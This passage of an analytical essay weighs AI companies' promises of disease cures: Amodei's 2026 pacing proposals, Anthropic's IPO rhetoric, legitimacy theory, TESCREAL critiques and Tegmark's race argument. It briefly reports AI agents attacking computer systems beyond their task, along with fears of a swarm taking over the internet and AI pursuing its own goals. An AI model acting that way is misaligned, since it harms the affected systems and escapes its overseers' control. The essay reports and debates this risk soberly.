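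The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and criticizes Bostrom and Amodei for arguing for it. Häggström is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chances of reaching 65.

A smaller disaster could also delay cures. After 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, American regulators suspended several trials and the field took years to recover. A serious AI accident might provoke a much broader ban, and a slower start that avoided the accident would then get medicines to patients sooner. Rao (2026) condenses this kind of argument into the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

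Society could also slow general AI while speeding up medical tools like AlphaFold. If those tools can deliver most of the cures, delaying general AI would lead to far fewer than 37 million deaths a year. Bostrom accepts this reasoning. If we became confident that we could cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. He thinks such breakthroughs are more likely if superintelligence is several decades away, since new treatments take years to test and distribute.

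The separation has limits, because drug development includes many jobs that only general models can now do, and a medical tool that designs proteins could help someone design a weapon. But governments can speed up the slow steps after discovery without making AI more capable. *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei proposed doing this alongside stricter controls. He wanted the FDA to set standards now for accepting AI-driven methods such as simulations. He also wanted mandatory outside testing for the most capable models, with a government power to block unsafe releases.

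### How Amodei argues for both

Amodei's position on slowing down changed a good deal during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he warned that powerful AI might be only a year or two away. He worried that it might pursue goals of its own, help terrorists or dictators, or cause mass unemployment. But he asked only for limited rules, and said much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. As Quartz noted, he also called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap", because so much money makes restraint difficult.

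By September, Amodei thought stronger action was necessary. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task in what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

The essay opens with the cures, and Amodei writes that he feels the urgency personally because his father died and he survived a cancer that was untreatable fifty years ago. He still argues for slowing down. He proposes that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, and that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress and seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He says slowing down doesn't mean halting training or technical progress.

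Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He now believes that "an extra year or two", well used, could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles Bostrom's view that time is worth most when researchers have the real system to study. In the worked example, a delay of one or two years would lose 37 to 74 million lives, so it would have to lower the risk by 0.45 to 0.9 percentage points to break even. Amodei's proposal passes that test if he puts the risk at more than 2% and thinks two years would halve it, but he doesn't give either number.

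In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The promise of cures is therefore an argument against stopping AI development but not against slowing it down. He also rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the risk depends on what developers and governments do.

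Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei always opens with AI's potential, and that he claims without argument that good choices can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair because the case against stopping depends on that claim. If the remaining risk were 10% after every sensible precaution, the promise of cures would be a much weaker reason to continue.

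### How long a delay?

Amodei's most specific proposal is a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work, and pausing general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve.

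These delays are short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, and that a 14-day rule would postpone it by about four weeks. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. If cures were delayed as long as white-collar automation, the 60-to-90-day rule would lead to 11 to 16 million more deaths in the worked example and would need to cut the risk by 0.13 to 0.19 points to offset them. The 14-day rule would lead to about 3 million more deaths and need a cut of about 0.03 points.

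Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and then many years of slower development under a deal with China. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would lead to 372 million deaths and would break even if it cut the risk of extinction by about 4.5 percentage points. That is a heavy toll, but accepting it is reasonable for someone who thinks the alternative is a large chance of extinction.

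In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that 14-day waits over six more generations of models would give humanity only 84 more days. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay, whatever its competitors do. Amodei would answer that Anthropic is not on such a course. Even so, the wait Anthropic has adopted is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one he wants the law to require.

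The waiting period restricts using a new model to improve AI but not using it in biology, so Anthropic's own scientists could use it to research muscular dystrophy on the first day. The pause in general releases is more likely to delay medical research, because researchers at other organisations will have to wait for the new models.

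## Does the promise mainly serve to make the companies look legitimate?

Building AI on the scale that Amodei describes requires a lot of cooperation. Investors have to pay for the computers, towns have to put up with data centres, and governments have to let companies release their models. A promise to cure cancer gives each of them a reason to cooperate, and on the legitimacy account that is its main purpose.

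### Why people accept an organisation

The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the usual definition of legitimacy in "Managing Legitimacy" (1995). An organisation is legitimate when people generally assume that its actions are desirable or proper by the standards of their society. Because this is a matter of what people assume, a company can seem legitimate without deserving to. Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by people's reasons for granting it:

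- Pragmatic legitimacy comes from self-interest. An investor supports a drug developer because the shares may rise, and a patient supports it because the drug may work.
- Moral legitimacy comes from a judgement that the organisation is doing the right thing. A healthy person with no shares can still approve of a company that cures other people.
- Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. People take hospitals so much for granted that they hardly ever ask whether society should have them.

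A promise of cures could help a company gain all three kinds of legitimacy. Suchman thought cognitive legitimacy was the hardest to win and the most durable. An AI company would have it if people could no longer imagine medicine advancing without its models.

Trying to look legitimate can also backfire. Blake Ashforth and Barrie Gibbs argued in 1990 that audiences are most suspicious of an organisation's claims about itself when they already doubt it. Such claims are therefore least likely to win trust for the companies that most need it.

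### How a promise can bind the person who makes it

Sociologists of expectations study what predictions about technology do before anyone knows whether they are true. In the 1990s, Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described a cycle that runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone announces that a technology could do something that other people want.
2. Funders, governments or rivals take the claim seriously enough that ignoring it starts to look risky.
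3. The people who made the promise get money, staff and time. For a while, early failures don't count against them.
4. The promise becomes a requirement. Funders ask for milestones, and people who miss them lose credibility.

A promise can win support at first and later restrict those who made it, as happened with Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace. Chip companies planned around the prediction because each expected its rivals to keep up, so it became an industry target.

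Many promises never reach the fourth step. When scientists announced a draft of the human genome in June 2000, President Bill Clinton predicted that it would revolutionise the treatment of most, if not all, diseases. Genome sequencing has since become very useful in medicine, but Clinton set no date by which his prediction could be judged to have failed. Amodei has given a date, and in 2026 people began to hold him to it.

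### From "cliche" to "relics of the past"

On August 15, 2026, Amodei posted a message on X, partly to answer a critic who blamed his warnings for turning the public against AI (Fortune, 2026). Amodei blamed a much older "crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry. In the passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, he called the claim that AI will cure cancer "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and wrote that most people find it deceptive. He thought that no glitzy marketing campaign would help and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer."

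*Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that Amodei also mentioned "early glimmers" of potentially incredible results in biology and vowed to avoid empty promises until there were real accomplishments. As an industry insider, he was describing the fourth step of the cycle. He thought the industry had already used up the trust its promises had earned and now had to produce results.

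Constantin (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises*, noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and that its backers expected a $2 trillion valuation that depended almost entirely on what the technology would do later.

Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, with a letter from its seven founders. They wrote that AI, "if managed well", could bring cures for major diseases within reach. The letter also describes more ordinary achievements. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the founders' claim that the company's work can cut the time needed to write a clinical trial report "from months to minutes".

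In Anthropic's roadshow video, released on November 10, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". Nine days later, shortly before the shares began trading on the Nasdaq, he talked about his father, who died a few years before there was a cure. *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (Singh, 2026) suggests judging the company by how many of those years it can save for someone else.

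| Date | Statement | What Amodei or the founders said about disease | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | A different goal for each disease, including a 95% fall in cancer | Powerful AI has arrived and everything goes right |
| August 2026 | Post on X | Talk of curing cancer is a cliché; only a cure will win trust | No forecast |
| October 2026 | Founders' letter | AI could "potentially" cure cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and major infections | "If managed well" |
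| November 10, 2026 | Roadshow video | Four diseases will be "relics of the past" in under ten years | "I think" |
| November 19, 2026 | Nasdaq speech | AI could help scientists find the next treatment sooner | No date |

The timetable changed less than the wording did. In January 2026 Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. Adding the essay's five to ten years to that estimate gives a range from early 2032 to early 2038, and the video's deadline of November 2036 excludes only the latest part of it.

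The outcomes changed more. In 2024 Amodei forecast better treatments for heart disease and gave no figure, but in the video heart disease disappears along with the other diseases. The video also included mental illness, which was not on the founders' list of diseases that AI might cure. Marcus singled out that part of the forecast as "absolute fantasy".

The S-1 is more cautious than the video, as expected of any company. The change since August is harder to explain, because Amodei told the public then that such promises no longer worked and that he would avoid empty ones. He may have decided that the enzyme discovery in September made this promise less empty, though nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

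### A licence to operate

Amodei also said in the video that the company which "gets the risks right" will have "the license to operate that society trusts". Mining companies popularised the phrase "license to operate" in the 1990s, after learning that a government permit was not enough if people living near a mine blockaded the road.

Amodei expected Anthropic to win permission through safety, and then to use that permission to build the benefits. He was telling investors that trust is a business asset and that Anthropic's caution would help it gain trust. This supports the view that Anthropic cares about legitimacy. It is weaker evidence that the company promises cures to gain legitimacy, though it can look like an admission of that at first.

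If the forecast was supposed to win trust, it did badly outside the investor audience, much as Ashforth and Gibbs would have expected. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, said it was impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. Eric Topol and Dave Ricks, who both like the idea of AI in medicine, also rejected the timetable, which Topol called "an unattainable objective". TechSpot reported that the biotechnology executive Rami Elghandour said making such claims in a share offering reeked of desperation. Alheli Picazo, another commentator whom Marcus quotes, wrote that the more fantastical the predictions become, the stronger the case against trusting the people who make them.

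The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* describes Topol as a Demis Hassabis "superfan", so he does not distrust AI leaders in general. Hassabis has made a similar forecast, but he had already given biologists AlphaFold, which probably earned him some patience.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed a related pattern when he studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. The engineers who built the systems knew their weaknesses, while people who relied on them without having built them were more confident in them. Drug developers, who run clinical trials, are in the engineers' position. Amodei trained as a biologist, but his company has never run a trial.

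### Is it like Theranos?

Marcus wrote that Amodei's claims would have made Elizabeth Holmes blush. Holmes founded Theranos, which said its machines could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors. Charlotte Alter, another critic Marcus quotes, asked how Amodei differed from Holmes, since both seemed to use "can" to mean that something might one day be possible.

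Holmes misled investors about what her machines could already do, and Theranos secretly ran many of its tests on other companies' equipment. Amodei, by contrast, made a prediction that anyone who knows how long clinical trials take can dispute, as dozens of people did within a day. Marcus's comparison would be fair if Anthropic had invented laboratory results, but he offers no evidence that it did.

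A prediction can still mislead investors, and American law gives them limited help when it does. The safe harbour that protects public companies' forecasts doesn't cover initial public offerings, so Anthropic can't rely on it. But courts rarely punish an honest opinion for turning out wrong, and Amodei said "I think". Investors also have at most five years to sue for this kind of fraud, so if cancer is still common in November 2036, it will be too late to sue. Anthropic is therefore much more legally accountable for statements about its present business than for predictions about the end of disease.

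### What the critics think the promise is for

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the broader claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will eventually solve everything seems to justify any investment and any harm along the way. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's energy use by saying that people aren't organised to fix the climate and AGI has a better chance. The institute objects that this treats climate change as a problem that needs an invention, when much of what is missing is political will. The same objection applies to hepatitis C, which doctors can already cure.

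The institute also worries that governments might stop paying for ordinary science if they expect AI to make the discoveries. This would be perverse, because AlphaFold depended on decades of publicly funded measurements.

Part of the institute's case rests on doubts that the technology will work. The institute cites a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Those doubts look less convincing now, as the enzyme discovery suggests. But the rest of the argument doesn't depend on AI failing, because a technology can be as powerful as its makers say and still give them an excuse for harm to other people.

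Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, thinks that stories of apocalypse and salvation both divert attention from data centres and military AI. She argues that such talk is convenient for executives whether or not they sincerely believe it. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings of September 2026 came as opposition to data centres was growing.

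Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants headlines about AI destroying humanity, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation. So Lennard is probably wrong that talk of doom makes the public forget about other harms. The experiments don't settle whether talk of cures does, or whether either story distracts legislators, who have limited time.

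Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, accuses executives of treating public anger as a messaging problem. The accusation fits Zuckerberg, who complained in his 2026 letter that AI developers' discourse is "so filled with doom". It is unfair to Amodei in August, when he had just written that messaging wouldn't work, but less unfair to him in November.

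### Did he believe it before he had anything to sell?

Amodei's defenders can point out that he cared about curing disease long before he had a company. Fortune (2025) recounted that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later. Amodei and his co-founders didn't start Anthropic until 2021, so it would be strange to treat his conviction as publicity invented for a share sale.

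His father's death explains Dario Amodei's urgency, but not why he thinks a decade will be enough. He published the ten-year forecast in 2024, when Anthropic was already selling Claude and raising money. Personal loss is also less useful as a defence of OpenAI, whose founders named no disease when they announced it.

The promise could be sincere and still serve mainly to make the company look legitimate. Investors and customers find a founder with a true and painful story more persuasive than one with a slogan, so the promise may help Anthropic's reputation more because Amodei means it.

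### Does admitting the risks show good faith?

Anthropic warns people that its product might kill them, which a company that only wanted to look good would presumably not do. Nolan found a warning in its S-1 about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, notes that risks take up about 30% of the filing.

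But every company lists risks in its S-1, because investors can sue over the ones it leaves out. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic lists how AI could harm its shareholders and leaves out how it could harm everyone else. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of people losing their skills. Skill loss can happen in medicine itself. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors who had grown used to AI during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found a precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before AI arrived.

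Mowshowitz thinks that in the filing Anthropic plays down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (writing as So8res, 2026) makes a similar complaint about interviews. Soares says that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject, and later put the chance of things going wrong at "not all that high".

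Anthropic is still remarkably frank compared with most companies. It even tells investors that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", and a company would be unlikely to take that legal risk just for appearances. But Amodei wrote in August that honesty about risks may do more for public trust than ignoring them. Because he expects candour to bring this benefit, it can't show that he would be candid without it.

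Anthropic's work on rare muscular dystrophies and the OpenAI Foundation's grants for public data count against the idea that the promise is only for show, because a press release would have cost less.

By August, Amodei thought the promise no longer persuaded the public. If its main purpose had been to win the public's trust, he would have had little reason to keep making it. Yet in November he made it again, in stronger terms, to people who were deciding whether to buy shares. This is rough evidence, but it suggests that the legitimacy account is most accurate about investors, and that Anthropic wanted pragmatic legitimacy from them. CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) similarly described curing disease as the company's plan for sustaining its growth.

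### Does the promise win anyone over?

Anthropic sold investors 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had told them to expect. But its revenue comes mostly from uses of its models other than curing disease, and many investors would probably have bought the shares even if Amodei had never mentioned cancer.

Polls suggest that the public finds the medical promise fairly believable but doesn't like AI any better for it. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 44% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care over the next 20 years, but only 17% expected a positive effect on the country as a whole. Later that year, Pew found that about two-thirds of Americans wanted AI to play at least a small role in developing new medicines. Amodei may therefore have exaggerated when he wrote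 that most people think the claim is deceptive, although someone can expect AI to help doctors and still be cynical when an AI company says it will.

Public attitudes toward AI have worsened as the promises have grown louder. The share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to half, according to Pew figures that Constantin cited in August, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Fortune (2026) reported that in Pew's 2026 survey most Americans thought AI was advancing too fast, and that more than three-quarters of people in a Quinnipiac poll trusted AI only rarely or sometimes. The promise of cures hasn't prevented this decline, but it may have slowed it. People were also hearing about lost jobs and data centres during those years, and polls can't show what they would have thought without the promise.

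An experiment could test whether the promise makes AI companies look more legitimate, but the closest one concerns drugs. Tamar Krishnamurti and colleagues (2015) gave about 600 Americans short descriptions of a new cancer drug. All the descriptions gave the same facts, but some also called the drug "promising" or a "breakthrough", and people who read those words were more likely to think that it worked well. Hopeful language about medicine can therefore persuade people who have no reason to suspect the speaker. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with a forecast about AI and tell some participants that it came from a company selling shares.

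Even a real cure might not bring the trust that Amodei expects. An OpenAI employee replied to his August post that the pharmaceutical industry constantly delivers advances and is still one of the least trusted industries. She wrote that people would also judge AI companies on their prices, their lobbying, how they share the gains and who ends up with the power. Gilead's hepatitis C pills cured nearly everyone who took them, but two US senators spent 18 months investigating why the pills cost so much.

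## Does talk of cures hide more sweeping aims?

The concealment account is that executives talk about curing cancer to distract from less popular plans. *Machines of Loving Grace* is an unlikely place to find hidden plans, since Amodei published it on his own website, but much of it has nothing to do with relieving suffering. He makes twelve forecasts about the body and the mind, in two lists. Eight are about illness, and the last two on each list are about improving people who are already well.

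### Beyond being well

Amodei writes openly that biology could go beyond curing disease, raise the baseline of human health and deal with everyday problems that we now take to be part of the human condition. He calls one result "biological freedom". He starts from things people already have, such as birth control, fertility treatment and weight-loss drugs, and ends with full control over weight, appearance and reproduction, so that people can "choose what they want to become".

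His case for lifespans of 150 years also starts with disease. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he thinks another doubling is "on trend" for a compressed century. The trend is weaker support than it looks, because life expectancy can double without the oldest people living any longer. If half of all children die at the age of two and everyone else lives to 75, life expectancy is 38.5 years. If doctors save all the children, it rises to 75. Medicine can't double life expectancy that way again, because hardly any childhood deaths are left to prevent.

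Amodei admits that slowing ageing would take different methods, but he trusts the trend anyway. He notes that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Even a 50% gain on 75 years would be only about 112 years. Once people reach 150, he suggests, medicine might improve fast enough for most people alive today to live as long as they want, though he says biology may not allow it.

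The forecasts about the mind also move from curing illness to improving ordinary life. Amodei begins with depression, schizophrenia and addiction. He then turns to people who are quick to anger, often drowsy or bad at coping with change, and hopes that "everyone can get their brain to behave a bit better". Finally, he notes that many people have had extraordinary moments of inspiration, compassion or beauty, which drugs can sometimes bring on, and concludes that such moments could fill a larger part of our lives.

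Each step has a familiar precedent, which makes the sequence persuasive. Coffee already helps people concentrate, and the pill gives them control over reproduction. But the moral argument weakens along the way. A child with malaria has a claim on other people's help. A healthy adult may be right to want more moments of transcendence, but that is a poor reason for everyone else to accept the risks of building powerful AI.

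### A coalition, an economy and a novel

Amodei's answer to war and dictatorship is an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale it up quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and share AI's benefits with countries that supported its strategy (the "carrot"). Eventually its rivals would do better to stop competing and accept the same bargain. If the coalition kept its lead, the result could be an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed, when many people thought liberal democracy had won for good.

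Amodei's proposal to offer countries the benefits of AI in exchange for political support fits awkwardly with his argument, elsewhere in the essay, that all children have an equal right not to die of preventable diseases. He doesn't say whether the coalition would withhold medicines from anyone or limit the bargain to other technologies.

He even expects cures for mental illness to strengthen democracy, writing that good mental health is associated with weaker support for authoritarian leaders.

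Amodei's economic passages start from poverty and end with ideas for replacing the present economy. He suggests that AI systems could run their own capitalist economy and give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based on values that ultimately came from humans. He also suggests Whuffie points, a reputation-based currency from a Cory Doctorow novel. He says that all these ideas have "tons of possible problems", so he is speculating rather than proposing a programme.

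Near the end, Amodei turns to *The Player of Games*, one of Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, a society whose principles he considers similar to his own. The hero travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler by a complicated game, and beats the emperor at it. Amodei thinks the story illustrates how fairness and cooperation win even in a contest designed by people who despise them. But the people of the Culture also live for centuries, release drugs from their own glands at will, and leave most of the important decisions to vastly superior machines called Minds. The Culture's agents manipulate the hero into going because they want to bring the empire down. A suspicious reader could find biological freedom, rule by machines and the defeat of autocracy in the novel.

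### The case that cures are a cover

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that aims like these preceded the respectable reasons. In a 2024 paper, they trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a cluster of movements they call TESCREAL, short for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to transform human beings. Several of the other groups expect superintelligent machines or hope to settle space, and longtermists give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

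Torres sketched the history in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Early eugenicists tried to control which people had children. Some of them then asked why they should stop at perfecting humanity when they might surpass it, and from the 1970s genetic engineering offered a faster way to try. Gebru said she had been surprised to find a direct link between eugenics and AGI. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote the first book on AGI, hoped to create beings that were no longer human.

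According to the summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, people in this movement use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. If that is right, they already wanted to build the technology, and curing cancer is an attractive reason they added later.

The science journalist Adam Becker attacks many of the same ideas in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He calls them an ideology of technological salvation, in which people only have to get AI right and technology will take care of everything else. The political scientist Henry Farrell applies this criticism to Amodei in his review of the book, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025). He compares Amodei's predictions to the promises of Renaissance alchemists, who told their royal patrons that a stone would transmute metals, heal the sick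 and prolong life. Farrell notes that Amodei expects AI to transform materials science, cure most cancers and double the human lifespan.

Becker's best argument starts from his view, shared by the AI Now Institute, that climate change is mainly a political problem. He told Justin Hendrix in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025) that a superintelligence could therefore solve it only by taking over the world, which nobody should want. The same reasoning applies to poverty. If a government is too corrupt or indifferent to help its poorest citizens, a clever plan won't help them unless someone can make the government carry it out. So a promise that AI will end poverty either assumes that governments will cooperate or implies considerable power over those that don't. Amodei, who imagines "AI finance ministers and central bankers" for developing countries, sees this difficulty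 and asks how to get governments to adopt them while respecting self-determination, but he doesn't have an answer.

Agreement about evils can also hide disagreement about everything else. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for accountable AI, call this an "illusion of neutrality". In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, they complain that people who warn about human extinction choose an outcome that almost everyone dreads, and so appear to be above politics while setting political priorities. They were writing about dangers, but their criticism also applies to cures. Almost everyone wants cancer cured, so a company that promises to end it can seem to have no political views.

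### Aims in plain sight

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan accepts part of Gebru and Torres's analysis, agreeing that people on opposite sides of Silicon Valley's arguments share assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for deaths. Yet both expect AI to decide humanity's future, and both think our descendants should spread across the stars. Republicans and Democrats similarly agree that citizens should elect their leaders, but that doesn't mean they belong to one party. Brennan points out that an effective altruist can worry about AI and still reject transhumanism.

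We can't infer much about Amodei's aims from his connection with effective altruism. The movement may have led some of its members to ambitions on the scale of galaxies, but it also includes more down-to-earth work. Amodei mentions in the essay that he was an early donor to GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and is best known for recommending things like malaria nets.

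The history of eugenics doesn't settle much either. Prominent eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, and nobody rejects clinical trials for that reason. The comparison is most relevant to embryo screening, which Amodei expects to prevent mental illness as well as genetic disease. He acknowledges that screening for complex traits will be controversial. He would leave the choice to parents, whereas the old eugenicists wanted the state to make it. Torres replies that this kind of liberal eugenics would restrict freedom in practice. That could happen if schools, insurers or neighbours blamed parents who didn't screen.

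The larger problem for the claim that talk of cures conceals more sweeping aims is that critics find their evidence in public sources. Gebru read Goertzel's book, and Becker quotes interviews and manifestos. *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*, published by Truthdig, lists many executives who have said that their technology might kill everyone, and notes that they said so publicly. Sam Altman has invested in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing, and has said in an interview that keeping people young might be better than fighting one disease after another.

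Becker himself describes people who have talked themselves into a convenient belief rather than people who are hiding one. He told Hendrix that the leaders of the industry are "true believers", and he said in Truthdig's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* that their ideas give them excuses for what they already want to do and let them see themselves as heroes. Farrell, who is no admirer of this community, thinks most of its members are no more hypocritical than anyone else.

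Becker also said in 2025 that AGI would not arrive within four years in any meaningful sense. That prediction looks much less likely to hold now that Anthropic's models do a growing share of the company's research. His charge of self-deception doesn't depend on the prediction, since people who are right about AI can still deceive themselves about their motives.

### What would show intent?

To prove concealment, a critic would have to show that a leader has a larger aim, expects the audience to dislike it, and talks about cures for that reason. Amodei's essay shows that he has a larger aim. He also concedes that some people may not find his vision desirable, which partly supports the second condition.

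The closest thing to evidence for the third is his explanation for avoiding "sci-fi" subjects, which he thinks put most people off. He says he isn't questioning whether the technologies are possible, and he considers mind uploading (copying a human brain into software) "almost certainly possible in principle". He leaves it out of his forecasts because he doesn't expect it within ten years of powerful AI. So he does choose his subjects partly for their effect on readers, but someone with a secret plan would be unlikely to publish his reasons for not dwelling on it.

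Internal documents would be much better evidence, such as a memo advising staff to bring up cancer whenever someone asked about enhancement, or an early draft of a speech with passages about lifespans that someone cut from the public version. A large, undisclosed budget for enhancement research would count too. Critics haven't produced anything of this kind.

A fairer charge is that AI leaders emphasize cures selectively. Someone who supports AI because they have heard only that it will cure cancer has not agreed to biological freedom, an "eternal 1991" or an economy run by machines. This can happen without leaders lying, because journalists who have to fit a headline into a dozen words will choose cancer over Whuffie points. But a company that knows this can't treat public enthusiasm for cures as support for its other aims.

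### A race that nobody wins

The coalition strategy has drawn the most detailed attack of any part of the essay. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who also works on AI safety, argued that it would be disastrous for the democracies themselves. He expects it to end in an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. If the democracies scale up AI quickly to beat China, he argues, China will race too, and both sides will neglect safety. He also thinks developers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He therefore calls the contest a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides would lose as soon as either one built AGI.

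A simple calculation shows what the two men disagree about. Suppose a country can either race, and win, or hold back. Let p be the chance of losing control of the AI if the country races, and q the chance if it holds back and an unhurried rival builds the AI instead. Let r be the chance that the rival does build it. If losing control does harm D, and a victory for the rival does harm A, racing is the better choice when

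p × D < r × (q × D + (1 − q) × A)

Suppose a rival's victory would be half as bad as losing control of AI. If the chance of losing control is 10% whoever builds the AI, racing makes sense when the rival is more than about 18% likely to go ahead. If racing raises that chance to 50%, the threshold rises to about 91%. Tegmark thinks that racing is very dangerous and that restraint would spread, because every country has selfish reasons not to lose control of its AI. Someone who thinks China will build AGI whatever anyone else does, and that racing adds little danger, will side with Amodei.

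Tegmark instead recommends "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Governments would license it much as they license medicines, and would forbid AGI until its makers could quantify the risk, as jet engine makers already do. He thinks tool AI could deliver nearly all the benefits people want, including the medical ones, and that AGI would be worth waiting a couple of decades for. The proposal's weakness is that it defines tool AI as controllable. Everyone wants controllable AI, but it is hard to know which systems qualify, for example whether an AI agent that manages experiments at 11 laboratories does.

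Amodei's 2026 proposals for slowing AI development bring him somewhat closer to Tegmark's position, though he still insists that authoritarian governments must not build powerful AI first.

Other critics object to the coalition's members rather than the race. A writer in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of a "shockingly simplistic" division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, at a time when the most powerful democracy is invading and threatening other countries. The objection is serious because Amodei hopes the coalition's advantage will last. People in a foreign country harmed by a permanently superior alliance could not vote out the alliance's governments, as its own citizens can. A lasting advantage is the aim in the essay that departs most from Popper's advice to make changes that people can undo.

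### "Dear peasants"

Altman made a related accusation on David Senra's podcast in August 2026. He said some people in AI in effect offer the world cures for all disease and very cheap goods, and in return want people to give up their autonomy and their influence over the future "in the name of safety". The New World quotes his parody of the offer, which begins "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". The peasants get a cure for cancer, material wealth and great entertainment, but they have to stop complaining and trust their benefactors to be better than dictators.

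Altman didn't name anyone. The New World assumed he meant Amodei, and teased Altman for having said that ten gigawatts might cure cancer. The joke is fair because Altman had made a similar promise, but it misses his complaint, which was about asking people to give up power in return. Altman hadn't asked for that, though he hadn't offered people any say over how OpenAI would use the ten gigawatts either. He also had a commercial reason to make a rival's caution look like a grab for power.

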